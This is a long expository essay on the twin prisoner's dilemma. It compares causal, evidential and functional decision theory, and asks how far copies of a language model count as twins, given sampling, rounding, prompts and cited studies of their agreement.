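# Copies of One Model in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma as a Test of Decision Theories

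## The twin prisoner's dilemma and the theories that disagree about it

The twin prisoner's dilemma is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given goals and beliefs ought to choose. Two players who reason in exactly the same way must each decide, without contact, whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. But because they reason identically, they will make the same choice, and both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969. For most of that time nobody expected to meet an exact psychological twin, and philosophers used the problem mainly to compare theories of rational choice. Language models have brought it closer to practice, because anyone with access to a model can run two copies of it and have them play each other.

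### The game and its payoffs

The ordinary prisoner's dilemma predates the twin version. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, discovered it in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it (Hofstadter, 1983, *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*). In the usual story, the police hold two suspects apart and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other.

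The exact numbers matter less than their order. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, gives the general condition: a lone defector gets the most, then come mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and a lone cooperator gets the least. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use small payoffs that make the sums easy, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

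| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore the dominant action, meaning that it yields more than cooperation (here, always 1 more) whatever the other player does. Two players who both act on this reasoning get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

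The puzzle assumes a one-shot game, in which the players meet only once, so neither can punish a defection later or build up a reputation. It also assumes that the payoffs include everything the player cares about. A player who also wanted the other to do well would have different payoffs and might not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Newcomb's problem and Lewis's argument

The philosopher Robert Nozick described a prisoner's dilemma between twins in 1969, in the essay that also introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both.

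Taking both boxes is the dominant choice because it brings $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports that in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

Several writers noticed that Newcomb's problem resembles the prisoner's dilemma. *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (Brams, 1975) treats the dilemma as a "symmetricized" Newcomb's problem in which both players are in the position of the person choosing boxes. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) argues that the two are a single problem and that "related" is too weak a word.

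His argument starts by restating the prisoner's dilemma with money. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the thousand. The payoffs are still those of a prisoner's dilemma: if both decline, each gets a million; if both take, each gets a thousand; and if only one takes, he gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each prisoner faces three facts. First, he can take a thousand dollars. Second, he may also receive a million, and nothing he does now can affect whether he does. Third, he receives the million only if the other prisoner declines the thousand. Newcomb's problem shares the first two facts and differs only in the third, because its million depends on a prediction.

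Lewis then loosens the requirement for a prediction. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot influence it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, provided that the million depends on some process whose outcome could have supported one. The best such process is a simulation, which puts a replica of the player in a replica of the situation and observes what it does. Replicas can vary in quality and in what they are made of, and one of his examples, in 1979, was "a pattern of bits in a computer". The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the fellow prisoner, and using that person as the replica turns Newcomb's problem into the prisoner's dilemma.

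Lewis calculated that, with a thousand and a million at stake, the two ways of thinking disagree once the player's estimate of how reliably the replica matches exceeds 0.5005 on average, which is barely better than a coin toss. Other payoffs give other thresholds.

He held that each prisoner should defect, however alike they are and however certain they are of deciding alike, because each "would be ratted on or not regardless". He had shown only that a person who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should also defect against a twin, and that a person who takes one should cooperate. Both cases belong to a wider class now called Newcomb-like problems, in which an act is evidence about something it does not cause.

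An ordinary prisoner's dilemma between strangers may not be a strong example of the class. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues for defection when neither player knows much about how the other decides, and likens that game to a version of Newcomb's problem with an impersonal prediction. Twins who know they are twins are in a different position, and the theories disagree most plainly about their case.

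### Hofstadter's superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached the opposite answer from Lewis in a 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) as a single move against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. He told his friends to aim only to win as much money as they could for themselves and to consult nobody.

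Hofstadter argued that if reason alone can settle the question, all rational players must reach the same answer, just as two students in different states both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. On this reasoning, they all choose C or they all choose D. Each prefers the $57 they get if all choose C to the $19 they get if all choose D, so each cooperates. He called reasoners superrational if they rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on without end.

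He knew that this could sound like a belief in magic, and he answered with the example of pupils who seal their answers in envelopes. A pupil who has written 49 notices the mistake and corrects it to 39. The answers already sealed in the other pupils' envelopes do not change, but the pupil's expectation of what they contain does. A player who switches from D to C is in the same position. He also considered players who randomise. If both players in a two-person game cooperate with the same probability p, but draw separately, the average payoff with his numbers is 1 + 3p − p², which is highest at p = 1. With the payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 it is 1 + p, so certain cooperation is again best.

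To his disappointment, fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector collected $43 and each cooperator $15. Not all the cooperators accepted his argument. One had tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in print as a defector. The weak point of the argument is its premise that reason alone leads every player to the same answer. The twenty players were clever, but they brought different habits and associations to the same letter, so none of them had much reason to treat their own choice as a reliable guide to what the others would do.

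### Three theories and an exact twin

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the player faces an exact twin, and both know it. Three theories of choice disagree about this case. Under all three, the player should pick the act with the highest expected payoff, which is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The theories differ over which probability to use. Carlsmith's *Can you control the past* describes the contrast between the two older theories as a difference over the kind of "if" in "if I cooperate".

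**Causal decision theory (CDT)** is the rule: choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The players are apart, so nothing one does can affect the other. The player assigns some probability p to the twin's cooperating and holds it fixed while comparing the two acts:

- Cooperate: 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p
- Defect: 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defection yields 1 more than cooperation at every value of p. The twin makes the same calculation and also defects, so each gets 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperation here "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign that the twin will cooperate but does not cause it to.

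Carlsmith objects that the player should not expect these payoffs. With p = 0.9, the calculation gives 1.8 for cooperating and 2.8 for defecting, but a player facing an exact twin would actually get 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The twins can only both cooperate or both defect, so a player who thinks "even if my twin cooperates, I do better by defecting" is considering a case that cannot occur.

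The causal theorist answers that a player who foresees defecting can lower p to 0, and the sums then become 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, which still favours defection. More generally, the causal theorist judges an act by what it adds to circumstances it cannot alter, and the twin's choice is one of those circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the parallel point about Newcomb's problem that, even with a perfect predictor, the person who took one box would have done better by taking both. Much of the dispute is about whether that comparison is legitimate when the case it describes is impossible.

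Soares and Fallenstein reject CDT but describe a case where it gives the right answer. If a programmer can alter one agent after the copying and before the game, the change doesn't affect the other agent, so the programmer should make the altered agent defect. But code written before the copying goes into both agents, so a programmer writing it then should not write an agent that follows CDT.

**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** is the rule: choose the act that would be the best news, given everything it is evidence for. The player now uses a conditional probability, the chance that the twin cooperates given that the player does. For an exact twin it is 1, and the chance that the twin cooperates given that the player defects is 0:

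- Cooperate: 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2
- Defect: 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1

Under EDT, the player therefore cooperates. The calculation does not depend on why the two choices are correlated, which could be because of shared genes, schooling or code, as long as learning one choice gives the player evidence about the other.

Soares and Fallenstein point out a technical problem with EDT. A deterministic agent that knows itself completely gives probability zero to the act it will not perform, and probability theory leaves probabilities conditional on a zero-probability event undefined. The agent needs some uncertainty about its own choice before EDT can compare the options.

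**Functional decision theory (FDT)** is the newest of the three, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, gave it its name and its fullest defence. Its rule is: choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. An exact twin runs the same procedure on the same input, so the player compares just two cases:

- The procedure outputs "cooperate": both cooperate, and the player gets 2.
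- The procedure outputs "defect": both defect, and the player gets 1.

The FDT player cooperates, and the numbers are the same as EDT's, but the reason is different. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to picture two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Both show 7336 because they compute the same function, though neither causes the other's result. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, because the second would still be pink if the first were green. An FDT player counts only connections that come from computing the same function, while an EDT player counts any connection that provides evidence.

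FDT owes something to Hofstadter's idea of superrationality. Altair traces the inspiration for timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, to Hofstadter. Hofstadter expected players to agree because he took reason to be the same for everyone, whereas agreement under FDT requires only that two systems carry out the same computation.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, set the three rules side by side as formulas. Write U for the payoff, d for a possible act and E for the expected value:

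- CDT maximises E[U | do(act = d)].
- EDT maximises E[U | act = d].
- FDT maximises E[U | do(policy = d)].

The plain condition "act = d" means learning that the act has happened and revising every belief to fit. "Do" means intervening to set something, so that only its consequences change. In CDT the player sets only the act in their own room, while in FDT the player sets the rule that produces both their act and the twin's. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat FDT as a relative of CDT that uses a logical notion of cause instead of a physical one.

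That notion is also the least developed part of FDT. If a procedure outputs "defect" on a given input, it does so by logical necessity, and imagining that it cooperates is like imagining that 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the theory's main drawback relative to CDT, though they regard the difficulty as technical. A reader's comment on Carlsmith's post illustrates the problem with two deterministic twins who have both defected. Supposing that either one cooperated leads to a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, so one can prove both that the other would have cooperated too and that it would still have defected.

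Against an exact twin, EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating, while CDT recommends defecting. Cooperation in this game is therefore evidence against a player following CDT, but it cannot show whether the player follows EDT or FDT.

### Instances of a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, which are billions of numbers that normally stay fixed while people use the model. A user or another program supplies a prompt, which is all the text the model has to work from and can include instructions, the rules of a game and any earlier conversation. The model uses its weights and the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. A sampling step picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The sampling temperature controls how random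 the picks are, and at zero the program always picks the most likely word or fragment. Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is the text they produce while working towards an answer.

An instance is one running conversation of a model, with its own prompt and random draws. A copy is an instance with the same weights as another. A near copy differs in its prompt, role, version or fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose). A model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each action, given its prompt.

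If two copies of a model play the dilemma with the same description of the game in each prompt and the temperature at zero, in principle they carry out the same calculation on the same input and reach the same answer, as the two calculators do. Their likeness comes from the way they were built, so philosophers don't have to stipulate it. People rarely meet exact copies of themselves, as MacDermott and colleagues remark, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them.

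Two players also don't have to be rational to be alike. Lewis noted in passing that two prisoners might be alike because both are rational or because both are prone to the same irrationality. Copies of a model may well be alike in the second way. If a quirk of training leads one copy to a bad argument for defecting, it will tend to lead the other to the same argument, and their choices will match just as well.

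Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, write that two agents match fully only if they share the same base model, quantization (the rounding of the weights to save memory), surrounding software and prompt. They think agents rarely meet an exact match in practice. Two agents that bargain for different customers have different instructions, and at any temperature above zero even identical prompts can produce different outputs. But users tend to pick from a handful of the most capable models, so agents that meet often share a model or a model family. Kundu and colleagues observe that philosophers and economists could long treat reasoning from similarity as a curiosity with little bearing on people or firms, but it is much harder to dismiss for agents that may run on the same weights.

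### How models choose and how a player should choose

Researchers can now run the game with copies of a model. They usually measure the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in an experiment in which the model cooperates. The model's reasoning traces offer some further evidence of how it reached those decisions. Such experiments can help show which theory, if any, describes how models choose, but they do not answer the normative question of whether CDT, EDT or FDT is correct about how a player ought to choose.

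The literature on human players sometimes separates how people play from how it is rational to play. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) contrasts two proposals for games between players who treat their own choices as evidence about others. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami offer theirs as a more accurate description of what people do, while Wolfgang Spohn claimed both that people behave as his proposal describes and that they are rational to do so. Kundu and colleagues treat their own model of similarity-based play chiefly as an account of behaviour, and ask whether it captures how language models decide.

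How people or models choose in the dilemma doesn't by itself show which choice is rational. When fourteen of his twenty friends defected, Hofstadter concluded that they had reasoned badly, and he still thought cooperation was rational. Lewis, who thought defection was rational, could likewise say that a model that always cooperated with its copy had learned to make a mistake. Copies earn 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, but using this to defend cooperation requires an argument about what makes a choice rational, and causal decision theorists have long had an answer to that argument. The correct theory, whichever it is, also doesn't predict what a model will do. A model trained on human writing has been exposed to arguments for both defection and cooperation, and it may repeat either without following any theory.

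## How far two instances of one model are twins

The argument for cooperating with a twin depends on the two choices matching. Two copies of a language model have identical weights, but their choices can differ. Numerical rounding varies between runs, the copies may have different prompts, and at any temperature above zero each copy makes its own random draws. The random draws weaken the argument most, even when the copies usually agree.

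### What happens at temperature zero

A formula turns a model's score for each possible next word into a probability. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives it as p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T), where z_i is the score of word i and T is the temperature. Lowering T makes the highest-scoring word more likely. In the paper's example, that word's probability rises from 0.45 at T = 2 to 0.64 at T = 1 and 0.87 at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs usually treat that setting as a special case. If "cooperate" and "defect" were the only possible words, a model that cooperated 70% of the time at T = 1 would cooperate about 84% of the time at T = 0.5 and every time at T = 0.

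Two copies with the same prompt should give the same answer at temperature zero, but rounding sometimes makes their answers differ. At limited precision, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), so the result of a long sum can depend on the order in which the chip does the additions. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on twelve set-ups, which differed in the type and number of graphics chips and the number of requests handled at once. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. The standard deviation was less than 2 points for a model of similar size without reasoning training. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on that test disappeared for both models.

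One example shows how a tiny rounding error grows. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two runs produced different words at that point, and each continued from its own text. Reasoning models write long traces with many near-ties between words, which gives rounding more chances to make two copies diverge.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced much of the variation on commercial servers to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The batch size changes with demand, and this can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Two copies can therefore diverge because another user sent a request at the same moment. Servers without graphics chips have the same problem, according to the lab (quoted in Willison 2025).

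Engineers can remove this source of difference, but doing so slows the model down. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the lab's modified software gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but lost about 61.5% of its throughput. Another method, LLM-42, reduces the slowdown by enforcing identical results only for the requests that need them.

In the twin dilemma, rounding matters most when a model is close to undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the noise in the probabilities and found it negligible near 0 and 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model gives "defect" a probability of 0.99 and answers in one word, two copies at temperature zero will almost certainly both defect. Copies that reason first may write different traces but can still make the same choice.

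### Different prompts, roles and histories

Small changes to a prompt can shift a model's policy. Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, had pairs of instances of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, play rock-paper-scissors. With one wording, the instances chose rock 61% of the time. They chose it 71% of the time when the prompt listed paper first and 80% when it listed scissors first. Some of that spread is chance, since a longer run with the first wording gave 69%. Still, two copies whose prompts list "cooperate" and "defect" in opposite orders may not have the same policy.

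Even a role label makes two instances near copies rather than exact ones, as when a prompt calls one Player 1 and the other Player 2. Under FDT the label can make a difference, though most people would expect it not to. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* points out that an FDT agent considers only what agents with exactly its own observations should do. In the essay's example, twins play a prisoner's dilemma in which one is a guard and the other an inmate. Both run the same procedure but on different inputs, so fixing its output for guards does not fix its output for inmates.

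Copies that start alike can also diverge. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that, because of one different word, escalates a complaint instead of looking up the order. The result of that action enters the agent's next prompt, so from then on the two copies are responding to different prompts. Two copies that meet after an hour of separate work have the same weights but may have very little of their prompts in common.

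Different versions of a model may be less alike than their names suggest. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal activity of 23 open models on the same texts. For each pair of models, it matches every layer of one with the most similar layer of the other and averages the similarity scores, so a model paired with itself scores 1. Models from the same family tended to score higher than unrelated ones, but the lowest score of all 276 pairs, 0.288, was for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. These scores measure how similarly models represent text, and two models that represent it differently could still make the same choice in a simple game.

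Near copies are also difficult for FDT. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* considers agents whose algorithms are similar but not identical. If an agent imagines changing its own algorithm's output and treats the change like a causal intervention, the output of a slightly different algorithm may stay the same. The essay argues that this version of FDT fails to ensure cooperation between realistic agents, and that in a better version the agent would treat its own output as evidence about the outputs of similar algorithms.

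### How often copies agree

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement of agreement between copies. The study gave 16 models and 301 people twelve open-ended requests, such as naming a city or a colour. Each model answered each request 50 times in separate conversations, at its default or recommended temperature. In one version, any valid answer was acceptable. In the second, players earned a reward only if they matched another player of the same kind, and in the third only if they differed from one. The agreement rate is the chance that two randomly chosen answers from the same group match.

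| | People | Copies of one model | Pairs of different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason to match or differ | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Even with no incentive to agree or differ, copies agreed far more often than people on average. The rate varied widely between models, from 92% for copies of Gemma 3 27B to 28% for copies of a small DeepSeek model. Gemma's copies still agreed 93% of the time when they were rewarded only for differing.

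Reasoning seems to make copies less alike. When Ballestero and colleagues repeated the version without incentives and told the models to think thoroughly, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45% among the 14 models still available. Lower temperatures raised agreement in all three versions, and higher ones reduced it. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy had little effect on its success, raising agreement by 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and lowering it by 2 points when differing was rewarded, although the models often mentioned the copy in their reasoning traces.

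These requests had many possible answers, so 58% agreement is high. The prisoner's dilemma has only two actions, and two players who each tossed a fair coin would agree half the time, so a moderately high agreement rate there would be weak evidence of anything.

### Independent draws from a known policy

Even a very high agreement rate is not the correlation that EDT relies on. Suppose that a model cooperates with probability 0.7, and that it knows this. To produce its answer, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs "cooperate" if the number is below 0.7. The other copy's program does the same with a number of its own. The copies agree in 58% of games (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But when one of them cooperates, that shows only that its own number was below 0.7. The chance that the other cooperates is 0.7 in either case:

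- Cooperate: 2 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 1.4
- Defect: 3 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 = 2.4

EDT therefore recommends defecting, as CDT does. The same is true for any other known probability of cooperating strictly between 0 and 1, because EDT's expected payoffs are then the same as CDT's. Two copies that each cooperate 99% of the time will nearly always make the same choice, but neither one's choice is evidence about the other's.

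In 1,000 games of rock-paper-scissors with one prompt, Vidler and Walsh found that the instances chose rock 69% of the time and the other two moves 17% and 14%. Two players choosing independently at those rates would tie in 52% of games (0.69² + 0.17² + 0.14²). The instances also tied in 52%, so their shared preference for rock accounts for all of the agreement without any link between their choices.

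Independence requires separate random numbers. Computers normally generate random numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value called a seed, so two programs with the same seed get the same numbers. Hydari and Iqbal prove that two copies with the same weights, prompt, software and stream of random numbers write identical text, as long as rounding causes no differences. At each step, the same text so far gives the same probabilities, and the same random number then picks the same next word. For such a pair, cooperation by one is conclusive evidence of cooperation by the other, so an EDT agent cooperates even if it knows that its policy is 0.7.

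Stored answers could have a similar effect. Vidler and Walsh report that OpenAI's service sometimes stores its reply to a prompt and returns it when an identical prompt arrives. When that happens, the second player's answer is the first player's stored reply rather than a new sample from the model. To avoid this, they added a unique identifier to each prompt in the one-shot games, which kept the samples separate but meant that no two prompts were exactly the same.

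### A model that does not know its policy

A model usually has no access to its own probabilities, and this uncertainty can restore the correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, the second is more likely to land heads, because the first is evidence about the coin's bias, though it has no causal effect on the second.

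Suppose a model thinks its policy is equally likely to be cooperating with probability 0.9 or with probability 0.1. If it cooperates, the probability that it has the 0.9 policy rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Its copy, which has the same policy, then cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the model defects, the probability that it has the 0.9 policy falls to 0.1, and the copy cooperates with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Under EDT, the expected payoff is therefore 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 for cooperating and 3 × 0.18 + 1 × 0.82 = 1.36 for defecting.

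If the possible policies are a little less extreme, 0.8 and 0.2, the figures become 0.68 and 0.32. The expected payoff is then 1.36 for cooperating and 1.64 for defecting, so EDT defects. The table compares these cases with some others.

| What the model believes about its policy | Copy cooperates if it cooperates | Copy cooperates if it defects | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting | EDT's choice |
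|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.40 | Defect |
| Anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 | Defect |
| 0.8 or 0.2, equally likely | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.36 | 1.64 | Defect |
| 0.9 or 0.1, equally likely | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.64 | 1.36 | Cooperate |
| 1 or 0, equally likely | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Cooperate |

Let a be the chance that the copy cooperates given that the player does, and b the chance that it cooperates given that the player defects. The expected payoff is 2a for cooperating and 3b + 1(1 − b) = 1 + 2b for defecting. EDT therefore cooperates when 2a > 1 + 2b, or equivalently when a − b is more than one half. With other payoffs, the necessary gap can be larger or smaller.

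When a shared but unknown policy p is the only link between the copies, the gap a − b equals the variance of p divided by m(1 − m), where m is the average value of p. The gap is 1 if p can only be 0 or 1, and it shrinks as intermediate values become more plausible. If p has two equally likely values, equally far from one half, the higher must be above about 0.85 for the gap to be large enough. Complete ignorance about p does not make the gap large enough, as the second row of the table shows. The model has to think that p is probably close to 0 or close to 1, without knowing which.

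Actual policies seem to lie near an extreme. Kundu and colleagues ran the one-shot dilemma with nine models, sampling each decision ten times. When the prompt did not mention similarity, eight of the nine defected essentially every time, and only GPT-4o, the oldest, mixed the two actions freely. A model that had read this result might be fairly sure that it too was a defector, but EDT could still recommend cooperating. Suppose the model is 95% sure that it cooperates with probability 0.01 and leaves a 5% chance that it cooperates with probability 0.99. Cooperating would then be so surprising that it would raise the chance of the second policy to about 84%. The copy would cooperate with probability 0.83 if the model cooperated and 0.01 if it defected, a gap well above one half.

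This result is unstable, though. If EDT recommends cooperating and the model reliably follows EDT, its policy must be to cooperate nearly every time. Once the model infers this policy, a rare defection would just result from its own random draw. The copy would almost certainly still cooperate, so defecting would score nearly 3, compared with nearly 2 for cooperating.

### The common source in a causal graph

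A causal graph makes it easier to see why knowing the policy has this effect. The graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. For two copies that draw separately, the main arrows are:

- shared weights and prompt → first copy's policy → first copy's act ← first copy's random draw
- shared weights and prompt → second copy's policy → second copy's act ← second copy's random draw

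Both acts also have arrows to the payoffs. No arrow or chain of arrows leads from one act to the other. The acts are correlated because the weights and prompt are a cause of both.

In this graph, an effect can be evidence about its causes, and so about their other effects. Seeing the first copy cooperate is evidence about its policy, the weights that produced that policy, and hence the second copy's policy and act. If the player already knows the policy, the act adds nothing to what the player knows about the weights, so it gives no further evidence about the second copy along this path. A shared seed would add a second path, with arrows from the seed to both random draws.

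MacDermott and colleagues use graphs of this kind, with source code in place of weights, to separate the three theories. EDT counts evidence along every path in the graph that can carry it. CDT intervenes on the act, which removes the arrows into it, so the act is no longer evidence about the policy or the twin. For FDT, they draw a different graph, with a logical arrow from the player's policy to the twin's.

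The ordinary graph is easier to check than the one with logical arrows. MacDermott and colleagues note that experimenters could in principle test the ordinary graph by assigning acts at random to similar agents and recording the results. Nobody can yet say what experiment would establish the logical arrows. With language models, a physical link can stand in for the logical arrows, because a developer who edits a weights file changes the policy of every copy that loads it. But an instance choosing its answer cannot make that edit.

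### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT have used the same point about closed routes to argue that EDT agrees with CDT. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains this "tickle defence" with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player feels a tickle in the left little finger exactly when the million is in the opaque box. Once the player has noticed whether the tickle is there, taking one box provides no further evidence about the million, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

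Real players feel no such tickle, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that a rational player's knowledge of their own beliefs and desires always serves as a substitute, which he called a metatickle. Whatever makes the player and the predictor agree can influence a rational choice only through those beliefs and desires, so once the player knows them, the act provides no further evidence about the state of the world. In symbols, P(S | A and T) = P(S | T), where S is the state of the world, A the act and T the metatickle.

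The defence works exactly for a copy that knows its policy and has a separate random draw. The policy plays the part of T, and in the example with 0.7, EDT defects. The defence fails for a copy that does not know its policy, unless the copy can learn it. An experimenter could try to help by putting the model's measured cooperation rate into the prompt, but this would change the prompt and might change the policy that was measured.

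Reasoning traces might also weaken the evidence that a model's answer gives about its copy's answer. Richard Jeffrey, whose version of EDT is the standard one, held that a person acts on the beliefs they have at the end of deliberation. When a model writes its answer, its trace is already part of its input. If the reasoning in the trace favors cooperation, that is some evidence that the copy's reasoning does too, but the model has this evidence before it answers. If the answer adds no further evidence, the copy is equally likely to cooperate whichever act the model chooses, and EDT recommends defection. However, a trace may leave out some of what determines the answer. If so, the answer still provides evidence about the weights, and the correlation remains.

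Huttegger thinks Eells and Jeffrey were too casual about deliberation, since Eells's basic argument does not explain where the beliefs in the metatickle come from. He also accepts Brian Skyrms's proof that their account of deliberation does not reliably make EDT and CDT agree. His own account removes that obstacle in many cases, and he finds that the theories still conflict only where decision makers expect not to be fully effective as agents. A model whose random draw can overturn the conclusion of its reasoning seems to be such an agent. But if the copies draw separately, one copy's conclusion being overturned is no evidence that the other's was, so EDT and CDT can still agree. If the copies share a seed, both conclusions would be overturned together, and EDT and CDT would conflict again.

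The defence also doesn't apply to exact twins that use no randomness, but for a different reason. For them, knowing the policy amounts to knowing the act, so no earlier knowledge could make the act uninformative. MacDermott and colleagues assume this in their version of the dilemma, in which an agent can discover what its policy does only by deciding. A copy at temperature zero that has not yet worked out its answer is in roughly that position, and under EDT a player in that position should cooperate.

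### Whether the shared procedure includes the random draw

FDT does not depend on whether the player knows its policy, so the tickle defence does not affect it. But it depends on what counts as the player's procedure. One possibility is that the procedure ends once the probabilities are computed, before the random draw. Copies with the same prompt then run the same procedure on the same input. As with Hofstadter's players who randomise, cooperating with certainty gives the highest expected payoff. FDT therefore recommends it, and the draw then makes no difference.

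Alternatively, the procedure may include the draw. MacDermott and colleagues suggest treating a random policy as a fixed rule that observes a source of randomness before acting. On this view, a model that cooperates with probability 0.7 observes a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates only if it is below 0.7. Two copies have the same rule but observe different numbers, much as the guard and the inmate have the same mind but different roles.

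FDT's recommendation now depends on how much of the rule the player chooses. In MacDermott and colleagues' formula, the player chooses the whole rule, and the best rule is to cooperate whatever number the player observes. They say that in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the player chooses only the output for its current observation. On a strict reading, this choice doesn't affect the copy's, because the copy has almost certainly observed a different number, so the player does better by defecting. A supporter of FDT could reply that the number is irrelevant to the game, so a sensible procedure would give the same output for every number. That fairly describes an ideal reasoner, but not a language model at a temperature above zero, because the model's sampling step is there to make the output depend on the number.

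## How much similarity makes cooperation pay

Two instances with different prompts, or two versions of one model, are only partly alike. A player that would cooperate with an exact copy still has to decide how much similarity is enough. Several formal models define a threshold, which is usually one half with the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1. The threshold changes with the payoffs and with what the player expects a dissimilar opponent to do.

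### The similarity equilibrium

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by switching to another policy alone. Kundu and colleagues drop the word "alone". In their model, all players start with the same policy, s. A player who considers switching to another policy, s′, expects each of the others to make the same switch with probability b and to keep to s otherwise. If no switch would raise any player's expected payoff on that assumption, s is a similarity equilibrium. For two players, the condition is:

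u(s, s) ≥ b × u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) × u(s′, s) for every s′

Here u(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y. If b = 0, the other player never follows, and the condition is that of a Nash equilibrium, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. If b = 1, the other player always follows, and the condition becomes u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, s′). The equilibrium is then the policy that gives the highest payoff when both players use it, which in the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate with certainty.

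The threshold in between comes from checking each outcome in turn:

- If both cooperate, each gets 2. A player who switches to defecting expects 1 × b + 3 × (1 − b) = 3 − 2b, which is more than 2 only if b is below one half.
- If both defect, each gets 1. A player who switches to cooperating expects 2 × b + 0 × (1 − b) = 2b, which is more than 1 only if b is above one half.

Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium when b is above 0.5, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below 0.5. EDT has the same threshold for cooperating with a copy whose policy is unknown, since the copy's probability of cooperating must be more than 0.5 higher if the player cooperates than if it defects. In the similarity model, b is that difference.

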